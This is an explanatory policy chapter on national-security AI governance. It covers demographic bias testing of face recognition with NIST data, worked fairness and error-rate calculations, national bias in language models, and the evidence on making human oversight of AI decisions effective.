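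### What the 2024 Framework required

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* told agencies to "identify and mitigate" factors that could contribute to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They had to find out whether a high-impact model performed significantly differently across demographic groups, for example in its accuracy, precision or reliability in predicting outcomes. Unlike the ban on unlawful disadvantage, this duty applied even when no one intended a tool to be unfair.

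The drafters left agencies to make the difficult choices about how large a difference counted as "significant", which groups to compare and how far to reduce a gap. The duty to compare groups also applied only "if applicable". That is sensible for a model that predicts engine failures, but in less obvious cases it gives a reluctant manager an excuse to skip the comparison.

### A worked check

Suppose a border agency compares the faces of 600,000 travellers with a watchlist. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match when the score reaches a set threshold. A careful check would go as follows:

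1. Choose the groups. Sex, age and region of origin are the usual starting points, and the agency should also test combinations of them. A system can treat men and women about equally on average and still do badly on older women from one region.
2. Choose the error that matters most. At a border, a false match can put a harmless traveller in a holding room. At an office door, the commoner problem is a failure to recognise an employee, who then has to show a badge.
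3. Measure the error in each group. Here the agency finds that the system falsely matches 0.01% of the 500,000 travellers in one group and 0.1% of the 100,000 in another.
4. Compare the results with a tolerance set before the test. This agency has decided that no group's rate may exceed 0.02%, and that no group's rate may be more than three times another's.
5. Fix the problem, by changing the threshold, the algorithm, the training data or the way officers use the result.
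6. Retest on new photos, and measure missed matches as well as false ones, because a fix for one often worsens the other.

The system produces 50 false matches in the larger group and 100 in the smaller, so a sixth of the travellers receive two thirds of the false matches. The overall rate is 0.025%, or one traveller in 4,000, and a manager who saw only that figure would probably find it acceptable.

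Errors this rare are hard to measure. If the agency tested 10,000 people from the larger group, it would expect one false match but have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need to test about 30,000 people without a false match to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 0.01%.

The quickest fix is to raise the threshold for everybody. If that cut both groups' false match rates to a tenth, the agency would have 15 false matches instead of 150. The smaller group's rate would be 0.01%, which is under the ceiling, but it would still be ten times the other group's rate, and the smaller group would still bear two thirds of the errors. The system would also miss more people on the watchlist. To meet both tolerances, the agency would probably need a different algorithm.

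Both tolerances are necessary because either one alone can be misleading. An agency could satisfy a rule about ratios by making the system worse for the larger group without making it better for anyone.

### What face recognition tests show

NIST regularly tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, and its results are the best public evidence on this subject. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the test most relevant to watchlists, in which an algorithm searches for one face among many. The database, or gallery, held 727,975 border-crossing photos of about 350,000 adults. NIST searched it with 858,098 good-quality photos of the kind people submit for visas. It divided people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia).

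For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery produced a false match. It then applied the same threshold to everyone. With one algorithm, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

Part of a gap like this comes from the makeup of the gallery. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to resemble somebody in it. NIST also publishes an estimate that adjusts for group size, which can shrink or reveal a gap. The gallery contained only 10,675 West African women, which held down their false matches. After the adjustment, one algorithm was about 60 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two Eastern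 European women, and another was about four times as likely.

Age makes the differences larger. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a NIST scientist, gives results for a 2023 algorithm that compares two photos at a time. The algorithm wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

False match rates matter more as a gallery grows, because each search compares a person with everyone in it. Grother gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that confuses one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches, and a thousand such searches for men about eight. Women would get nearly all the false matches, although they make up only a fifth of the gallery. Some algorithms do not compare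 each pair separately, so an agency has to test them directly instead of relying on this calculation.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, found more false matches among women, people of African and East Asian origin, the old and the very young. They also found large differences between algorithms. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to NIST's summary of the study. Some developers have since reduced the gaps, and the best current algorithms are very accurate overall, so an agency that buys a badly uneven one today could usually have chosen a better one.

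NIST advises users to set one threshold, based on the group with the most false matches. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the system to identify which group a face belongs to, which it usually cannot do. It would also mean treating travellers differently by race, which would invite a legal challenge.

The NIST results have limits that matter for security work. NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration from other continents. None of the four regions in the watchlist-style test covers the Arab world, so a counter-terrorism agency would need to run further tests. The photos are also better than most surveillance images. NIST has responded to this criticism by saying that the gaps in false matches appear even with good photos, and that poor photos may widen or narrow the gaps depending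 on the algorithm.

Mistakes outside the laboratory have been serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026. One woman who was eight months pregnant spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nine is surely an undercount, because it includes only errors that someone discovered and publicised. The cases also involve careless police work, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

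The pharmacy chain Rite Aid provides clearer evidence on that. It used face recognition cameras to look for suspected shoplifters, and federal regulators found more false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. They barred the company for five years from using face recognition in its shops.

### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose a tool detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless people in each of two groups. By those measures it treats the groups identically, but true cases make up 10% of the first group and 2% of the second.

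| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless people flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |
| People classified correctly | 94.5% | 94.9% |

An officer who trusts every flag equally will be wrong on about a third of flags in the first group and nearly three quarters in the second. The cause is the same base-rate effect that makes most flags wrong when threats are rare.

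To make flags equally trustworthy in both groups while keeping the detection rate at 90%, the agency would have to cut false alarms in the second group from 5% to about 0.9%. Harmless people in the first group would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, and they could fairly complain. In 2016 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups have the same proportion of true cases or the tool predicts perfectly.

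The Framework lists accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) as examples of performance. In the table, accuracy is almost equal across groups, but precision is not. An agency could therefore report no significant disparity or a very large one, depending on which measure it picked. It should choose the measure in advance, based on what officials will do with the result.

| Use | Main measure to compare | Reason |
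|---|---|---|
| Detention | Share of flags that are right in each group | Officials are about to act against a particular flagged person |
| Mass screening | False alarm rate among harmless people in each group | Nearly everyone screened is harmless, and they bear the delays and questions |
| Targeting | Rate at which the system labels civilians as targets, in each group and setting | The error can kill someone whom the law protects |

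Each use also needs a check for cases the tool misses. For detention and targeting, an agency should set an absolute limit on the share of flags that are wrong, as well as comparing that share between groups. If only 27% of flags were right in both groups, the error rates would be equal, but a flag would still be very poor grounds for detaining someone.

The percentages of true cases may also be unreliable, because agencies often estimate them from earlier arrests or watchlist entries. As with the two air routes, a group may appear to contain 10% true cases partly because officials looked harder at that group.

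### Bias in military targeting

In war, bias can cause a breach of the law even if nobody compares groups. The principle of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objects, but not civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

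If developers train a system on past strikes in which analysts recorded most adult men near a target as fighters, the system may learn to treat being a man of military age as evidence of fighting. It would then reverse the legal presumption of civilian status for men, and it might also overlook women who were fighting. A system could similarly mistake a crutch for a rifle if its training images included few disabled people.

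In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue that bias can make it harder for forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and take the precautions the law requires. Their analysis is legal and does not measure error rates. Militaries publish very little about how their targeting tools perform on different groups, so outsiders can explain how bias would lead to unlawful attacks but can seldom say how often it does.

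A commander who knows that a tool often mistakes farmers for fighters in one province has to allow for that before attacking, even if the tool's error rate is the same in the next province. The most useful test results therefore give error rates for specific situations, such as men carrying farm tools at dusk.

### Language models and foreign countries

An analyst's language model can also be biased for or against particular countries. This bias could distort a warning or a list of options in a crisis, though it doesn't directly harm anyone's civil rights.

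Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested four models on 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one test, each model voted on 66 failed draft resolutions as if it represented one of the five permanent members, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. A model scored +1 if it voted in favour where the country had voted against, and +0.5 if it was more supportive than the country but one of the two votes was an abstention. Errors towards opposition received the equivalent negative scores.

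All four models made the United States, Britain and France look more supportive than they had been. The scores for the United States ran from 16 to 24.5. GPT-4o mini scored minus 30 for both China and Russia, making them look far more obstructive than their records showed, while the other three models made China look slightly too supportive.

In another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country was most likely to have cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89% of the time, and GPT-4o mini named the United States about 60% of the time. The researchers count every such answer as bias against the country named, because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. That seems too strict, since Russia and the United States have cast most of the vetoes of recent decades and a well-informed person forced to guess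 would name them often. The voting test is better evidence because each question has a right answer.

Models may also give different foreign policy advice depending on which country they are advising. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Its scenarios were hypothetical, and the models it tested are now old.

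Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of newer models, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which focused on nuclear policy. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country the model was advising. They put each of 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

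The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the nuclear share also rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and a nuclear strike was possible.

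The North Korean result may or may not reflect bias. A weak state with few conventional options might have stronger reasons to threaten nuclear use, and Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether a difference is strategically appropriate. The finding still matters to an agency that uses a model to play an adversary in a war game, because the players could mistake a stereotype for intelligence about the adversary.

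The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. An analyst who asked once about India and once about Pakistan could easily mistake random variation for a national bias, or overlook a real one. A fair test swaps the countries in an otherwise identical scenario, shuffles the options and repeats each question many times. Suppliers have already replaced most of the models in these studies, so an agency would need new results for the version it uses.

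### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Security agencies often lack the data for any of these comparisons. Their files may not record religion or ethnicity, and collecting that information about innocent people creates a privacy risk. Drone video may show a person but not the person's age. Abroad, the important divisions may be between sects, clans or dialects, which American census categories don't cover.

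Small samples also make error rates hard to estimate. If an agency can find only 300 test subjects from a region and sees no false matches among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which is 100 times the rate for the larger group in the worked check above.

An agency still has several options:

- It can use a rough substitute for the missing fact, as NIST does with country of birth, and state how rough it is.
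- It can make pairs of invented records that differ only in a name or birthplace, and see whether the score changes. This needs no personal data and suits tools that read text.
- It can recruit volunteers, or ask an ally to run the test on its own population.
- It can have people who know the region review a random sample of flags for patterns.

An agency could quickly label the faces in a test set by using AI to guess their ethnicity. The Framework banned inferring ethnicity from biometric data alone, but a footnote probably allowed it here, because it excluded from the Framework's scope AI used in controlled conditions to carry out the required tests. The guesses would still be wrong for some people, perhaps most often for the groups the agency was worried about.

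If none of these methods works, the agency should record that it does not know whether the tool treats groups differently. Officials can then limit how they use its output. They might reasonably use an untested tool to suggest which documents to read first, but they should not use it to decide whom to detain.

### Two official meanings of bias

The 2024 Framework focuses mainly on systems that treat people unfairly because of who they are, whereas the Trump administration is more concerned with systems that promote a political view.

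In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. First, a model should be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and should acknowledge uncertainty. Second, it should be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. Trump told OMB to include these principles in contract guidance, with exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

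NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), extended the idea to security work by banning AI that would "embed ideological bias". The memorandum does not define the phrase or require agencies to compare a system's errors across groups.

There is a good case for a rule against ideological bias, because an intelligence service needs to know what is true, even when the truth is awkward. The 2025 order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. A model that softened a report on an extremist group because of the group's politics or religion could get people killed. One supplier's choices could also affect thousands of analysts at once.

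The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as ideology. A model that gives an accurate but unwelcome account of an ally's war crimes might look biased to an official who supports the ally. Suppliers that want contracts may adjust their models to suit whoever is in office, which would produce the bias the rule is meant to prevent.

Checks for discrimination have a firmer basis, because an agency can count false matches without settling any political argument. They also protect people who have no influence over the agency. But critics have a point when a developer goes beyond reducing errors and adjusts results to reach a preferred balance. If an agency forced its tool to flag the same percentage of every group, regardless of the evidence, it would flag some people it had no reason to suspect.

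Choi and colleagues distinguish bias as a gap between a system's output and reality from bias as a gap between its output and an ideal of equal treatment. A false match is bias of the first kind, so reducing false matches among Nigerian women makes a system more truthful as well as fairer. One system can therefore satisfy both sets of rules. The 2025 order objects to discrimination by race or sex, among other practices, and an official could defend comparing groups as a test of the reliability that NSPM-11 requires.

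The two aims conflict when the ideal requires an answer that the evidence does not support. They may also conflict in practice if staff avoid testing for disparities because it sounds like diversity policy. A manager could reduce that risk by describing the test as a check for errors and missed threats.

The same method can often check for both ethnic and political bias. An agency could give a threat-assessment model two reports that are identical except that one suspect has an Arabic name and the other an English one. It could then do the same with two reports that differ only in whether an armed group is on the far left or the far right. If the model's ratings differ within either pair and the evidence doesn't justify the difference, the agency has found a fault in the model.

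## Making human oversight effective

Testing will not find every fault in an AI system, so almost all the rules also rely on people to catch its mistakes. In the invented airport case, the border officer had the formal power to question the engineer's score but did not use it, and the agency could still have reported that a human made the decision.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system as it acts and steps in when something looks wrong. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and limits in advance and reviews overall results later.

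At an airport, an officer might approve every refusal of entry, or a supervisor might watch a row of automatic gates with a stop button within reach. Managers might instead choose the score at which the system flags a passenger and check the totals each month.

Approving every decision gives people the most control over each case, but it takes a lot of labour, and people may start approving out of habit. Supervising takes less labour, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Managers who only set limits can govern millions of decisions, but they will never see individual cases such as the engineer's file.

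A system's outputs often receive different kinds of oversight. If an officer reviews everyone the passenger tool flags and nobody it clears, the agency can truthfully say that a person reviews every detention, although no one checks for missed threats. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence.

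AI agents make this choice harder because one task may involve thousands of small steps. An agency could require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data outside its network, and have staff monitor the rest.

### What an overseer needs

Five conditions largely determine whether a person can do the job:

- **Information.** A score of 94 gives the officer nothing to check. A note that the name matches a watchlist entry only after transliteration, and that the dates of birth differ, gives the officer a reason to doubt it.
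- **Time.** The officer must be able to look at the evidence before the next passenger arrives.
- **Competence.** The officer needs to know how the system tends to fail, and to have practised on cases where it was wrong.
- **Authority to refuse.** The officer should be able to reject a flag without first winning an argument with a supervisor.
- **No penalty for refusing.** If managers rank officers by how many passengers they process an hour, stopping to check a flag will hurt an officer's career.

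An officer who releases a dangerous passenger flagged by an AI system may face an inquiry, while one who detains a harmless passenger probably will not. Following the flag is therefore safer for the officer, even when the evidence is weak.

Time is the easiest condition to check. If one reviewer receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each gets 2.4 minutes, with no allowance for breaks, phone calls or written reasons. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can complete 48, and the agency needs more than four reviewers to cover them all. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

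In war, people may have much less time to review an AI system's output. According to CIGI's *AI at War*, journalists reported that Israeli personnel often approved suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender in under 20 seconds. The report is disputed, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it is probably wrong.

### The duties in the 2024 Framework

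The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered some of these conditions for high-impact uses. Agencies had to develop processes to reduce overreliance on AI, including automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. They had to train operators on the specific product, including its limitations, risks and expected failures, and on how it worked in the setting where they used it. They also had to assess the operators.

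The Framework required "appropriate" human consideration or oversight of decisions based on AI. Agencies had to make clear who was accountable for those decisions and maintain a way to escalate cases to senior leaders for approval. They also had to give leaders a way to review uses that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy, and give operators a protected channel for reporting unsafe or abnormal system behaviour.

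Under these duties, the officer at the airport should have known about the problem with transliterated names and been able to send the case to someone senior. But the Framework set no minimum time for a review and gave operators no explicit right to reject an AI's recommendation. It also did not require agencies to measure whether reviewers caught mistakes, so an agency could complete the training and assign the responsibilities but still have ineffective oversight.

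### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer sees every answer, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers.

In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of them, leaving 70, but also changes 45 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones. The total is then 115 errors, or 11.5%, so the agency would have made fewer errors without the reviewer. If the reviewer caught 80% of the AI's errors, only 20 would remain, and with the same 45 new errors the overall error rate would be 6.5%.

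The general formula is:

**Combined error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w**

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrides. With the figures above, the reviewer has to catch more than 45% of the errors to help.

The standard for human reviewers rises as AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who caught every error but overrode 5% of correct answers would raise the error rate to 4.9%. Reviewers of a very accurate system therefore have to override it rarely and for good reasons.

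The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. The weaker reviewer, who corrects 30 errors and adds 45, would still be worth having if each correction prevented more than one and a half times as much harm as each new error caused. This could easily be true if the corrections kept people from being detained and the new errors only led to extra interviews.

### Experiments on trusting AI too much or too little

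People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tested both tendencies in a 2022 survey experiment, published in 2024. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

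People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, participants could see enough to check the advice. Across all of these rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment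 for differences between the groups.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias, but that comparison is doubtful. The study counted a round as a rejection if the advice was correct and the participant did not switch. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes many in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

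The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The label had nothing to do with whether the advice in the experiment was right, though it makes sense to pay attention to testing in real life. An agency that calls a tool "extensively tested" may therefore lead people to trust it more than they should.

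Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not assign anyone to training at random. Cadets also have much less experience than the officers who would use such tools.

Serving personnel showed more distrust of AI in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found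 no evidence of automation bias and warned against reading too much into a single study.

That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But a soldier can be wary of AI in general and still miss its mistakes. And when people are more willing to approve strikes after seeing more detail, that is an improvement only if they also get better at rejecting the bad ones.

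Some people ignore the AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee Australian officers 12 short films each. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether a person who appeared was a threat. Some films had AI-style labels on objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

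An officer reading a terrorism score cannot check it just by looking at the passenger, so the results from films and aircraft pictures may understate how much people rely on AI in intelligence work. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Months of good results could therefore make an agency's reviewers less alert to a rare failure.

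Reviewers may also miss bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) summarises an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. Human review is therefore no substitute for comparing error rates between groups before the system goes into use.

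In the military experiments, people seem to trust AI too much in some conditions and too little in others, and an agency cannot tell which applies to its own staff without testing them. These results do not support a claim as general as that of Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, which treats automation bias as the chief danger in military teams of people and machines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, and that studies in real workplaces are only beginning.

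### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that requiring it anyway makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a human has the final say.

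The same rule can also shift blame. If the engineer complained, the supplier could say that its tool only gave advice, and the agency could say that the officer made the decision. The officer, who had 2.4 minutes and no explanation of the score, would take the blame for other people's choices about the software and the staffing. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

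*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found a similar problem in a public register of government algorithms. The entry for a tool called Avola stresses that caseworkers have the final say. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers might not understand the tool well enough to spot its errors, or might assume it is neutral.

Green's alternative would keep people involved in decisions, but an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need approval before adopting the algorithm.

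One reply is that somebody has to answer for what a government does. In an assessment of NSPM-11 written with Nguyen, Horowitz argues that the right approach to military AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable through a chain of command that runs from the public to the warfighter. This is a convincing case for accountability, but it does not show that the person at the end of the chain can catch an error. Also holding accountable the senior official who chose the tool and set the workload would answer more of Green's complaint.

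There is also a practical reason to keep the officer at the desk, who can hear the engineer explain that the suspect has a different date of birth. An official who reviews the tool months before its launch cannot do this, so removing the officer would remove the quickest chance to correct the mistake.

An agency cannot openly describe a classified system, which makes public approval difficult. But it can still collect evidence that its reviewers catch errors and show that evidence to people with security clearances. Green is right that the presence of a human should count for little without such evidence.

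### Comparing the remedies

One way to make oversight more effective is to have the officer check the passport and travel record and enter a provisional decision, with a reason, before seeing the AI's score. This approach has some of the best experimental support. Green reports that it helps people use advice better. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

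The participants in the aircraft experiments also had to answer before seeing the advice, so their low rates of automation bias may not carry over to systems that show the AI's answer first. Requiring people to answer first also adds time to every case, and it cannot work where the AI chooses which cases a person sees.

**Training.** Green concludes that training cannot remove automation bias, and the West Point results do not show that it can. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. It concludes that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can each build in automation bias, and that efforts to reduce this bias can succeed and still not prevent every accident. The most useful training probably includes realistic cases in which the AI is wrong.

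**Inserting known errors.** A supervisor adds invented cases with wrong AI answers to a reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. Software already tests baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of fictional weapons to their X-ray images. The added errors may also keep reviewers alert. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

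Small samples leave a lot of doubt, as they do in tests of the AI itself. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate of about 60% to 90%. The agency must also remove the invented cases before anyone acts on them.

**Tracking override rates** takes little effort because the software can record every disagreement. A rate close to zero over thousands of cases suggests that reviewers are approving everything, unless the AI is almost perfect. But the rate alone does not show whether the overrides are correct. In the earlier example, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors overrides 125 answers in 1,000 and brings the error rate down from 10% to 6.5%. A reviewer who overrode 125 answers at random would raise it to 20%. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by overriding at random. Managers should check a sample of overrides and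 approvals against what later proved to be true.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends heavily on who can overrule the AI. The table applies the earlier figures to two reviewers who make independent mistakes. The AI alone is wrong in 10% of cases, and each reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers.

| Arrangement | Error if each reviewer catches 30% | Error if each reviewer catches 80% |
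|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 9.3% | 3.8% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding the AI gives the fewest errors because it prevents most mistaken overrides. But it also makes it harder to refuse a recommendation. When the AI recommends something grave, such as detention, it is better to let either reviewer stop the action, even if that leads to more errors overall. Some agencies might prefer to have a supervisor approve overrides, though Green warns that this needs testing too. It could prevent careless overrides, or teach staff that agreeing with the machine is less trouble.

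In practice, reviewers will not be fully independent. A second reviewer who sees the AI's score and the first reviewer's approval will probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. The second reviewer should work from the original evidence and decide before seeing the score or the approval.

**Slowing down grave decisions.** An agency could require an hour's delay, a written reason and a call to a specialist before it detains anyone based on an AI's output. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that they rely more on advice when a task is difficult. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the results do not show how much extra time alone would help. Delay does little harm when a traveller is sitting safely in an airport, but it can do serious harm when a missile is on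 its way. It also achieves nothing if the reviewer spends the hour on other alerts.

An agency can compare remedies by having the AI alone, a person alone and the two together assess the same past cases. If the two together do no better than the AI alone, the agency should change the review procedure or stop presenting the reviewer as a safeguard.

### What people can add to a better machine

AI now outperforms people at many prediction and classification tasks, and adding a person does not automatically improve the result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still much less accurately than the algorithm itself. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) cites research in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working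 alone.

The courts also provide some evidence on the other side. In one trial, judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study found that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. But a study of sentencing found that race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, and that Black defendants received longer sentences. Letting people override an algorithm allows both their knowledge and their prejudices to affect the decision.

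A reviewer is most likely to help by using information or abilities the AI lacks. The officer can look at the engineer's passport, take fingerprints or telephone an employer. The officer may also know that a new war has sent thousands of ordinary families along a route that few people used to take. After seeing three similar false matches in a week, the officer can report the fault so that the agency fixes it for everyone.

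People also have to decide what a prediction justifies. Even if a system correctly estimates that a flagged passenger has a 2% chance of being a threat, an officer must still judge whether that is enough to hold the passenger overnight.

Reviewers do not naturally focus on an AI's likely errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Some later proposed concentrating on cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks.

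That approach can save time and reduce errors. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 70 of them are among the 200 cases about which it is least certain. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors they see but wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers. Reviewing only those 200 cases would cut the overall error rate from 10% to about 5%, while reviewing all 1,000 would cut it only to 6.5%. In the earlier workload example, sending the reviewer a fifth of the 200 alerts would allow 12 minutes for each.

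The AI may give a wrong answer with high confidence. If it wrongly matches the engineer's name to the suspect's in this way, a reviewer who sees only low-confidence answers will never see the case. The agency should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of high-confidence answers, and every case in which the AI's output could lead to someone losing their liberty.

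## Human judgment in weapons, targeting and nuclear decisions

American policy does not apply the strictest rules on human review to every decision to use force, even though a mistaken air strike, unlike the wrongful detention of a traveller, cannot be undone. A Pentagon directive governs weapons that can choose targets for themselves, but software that recommends targets to people has no detailed public rules of its own.

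### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, though a supervisor may be able to stop it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

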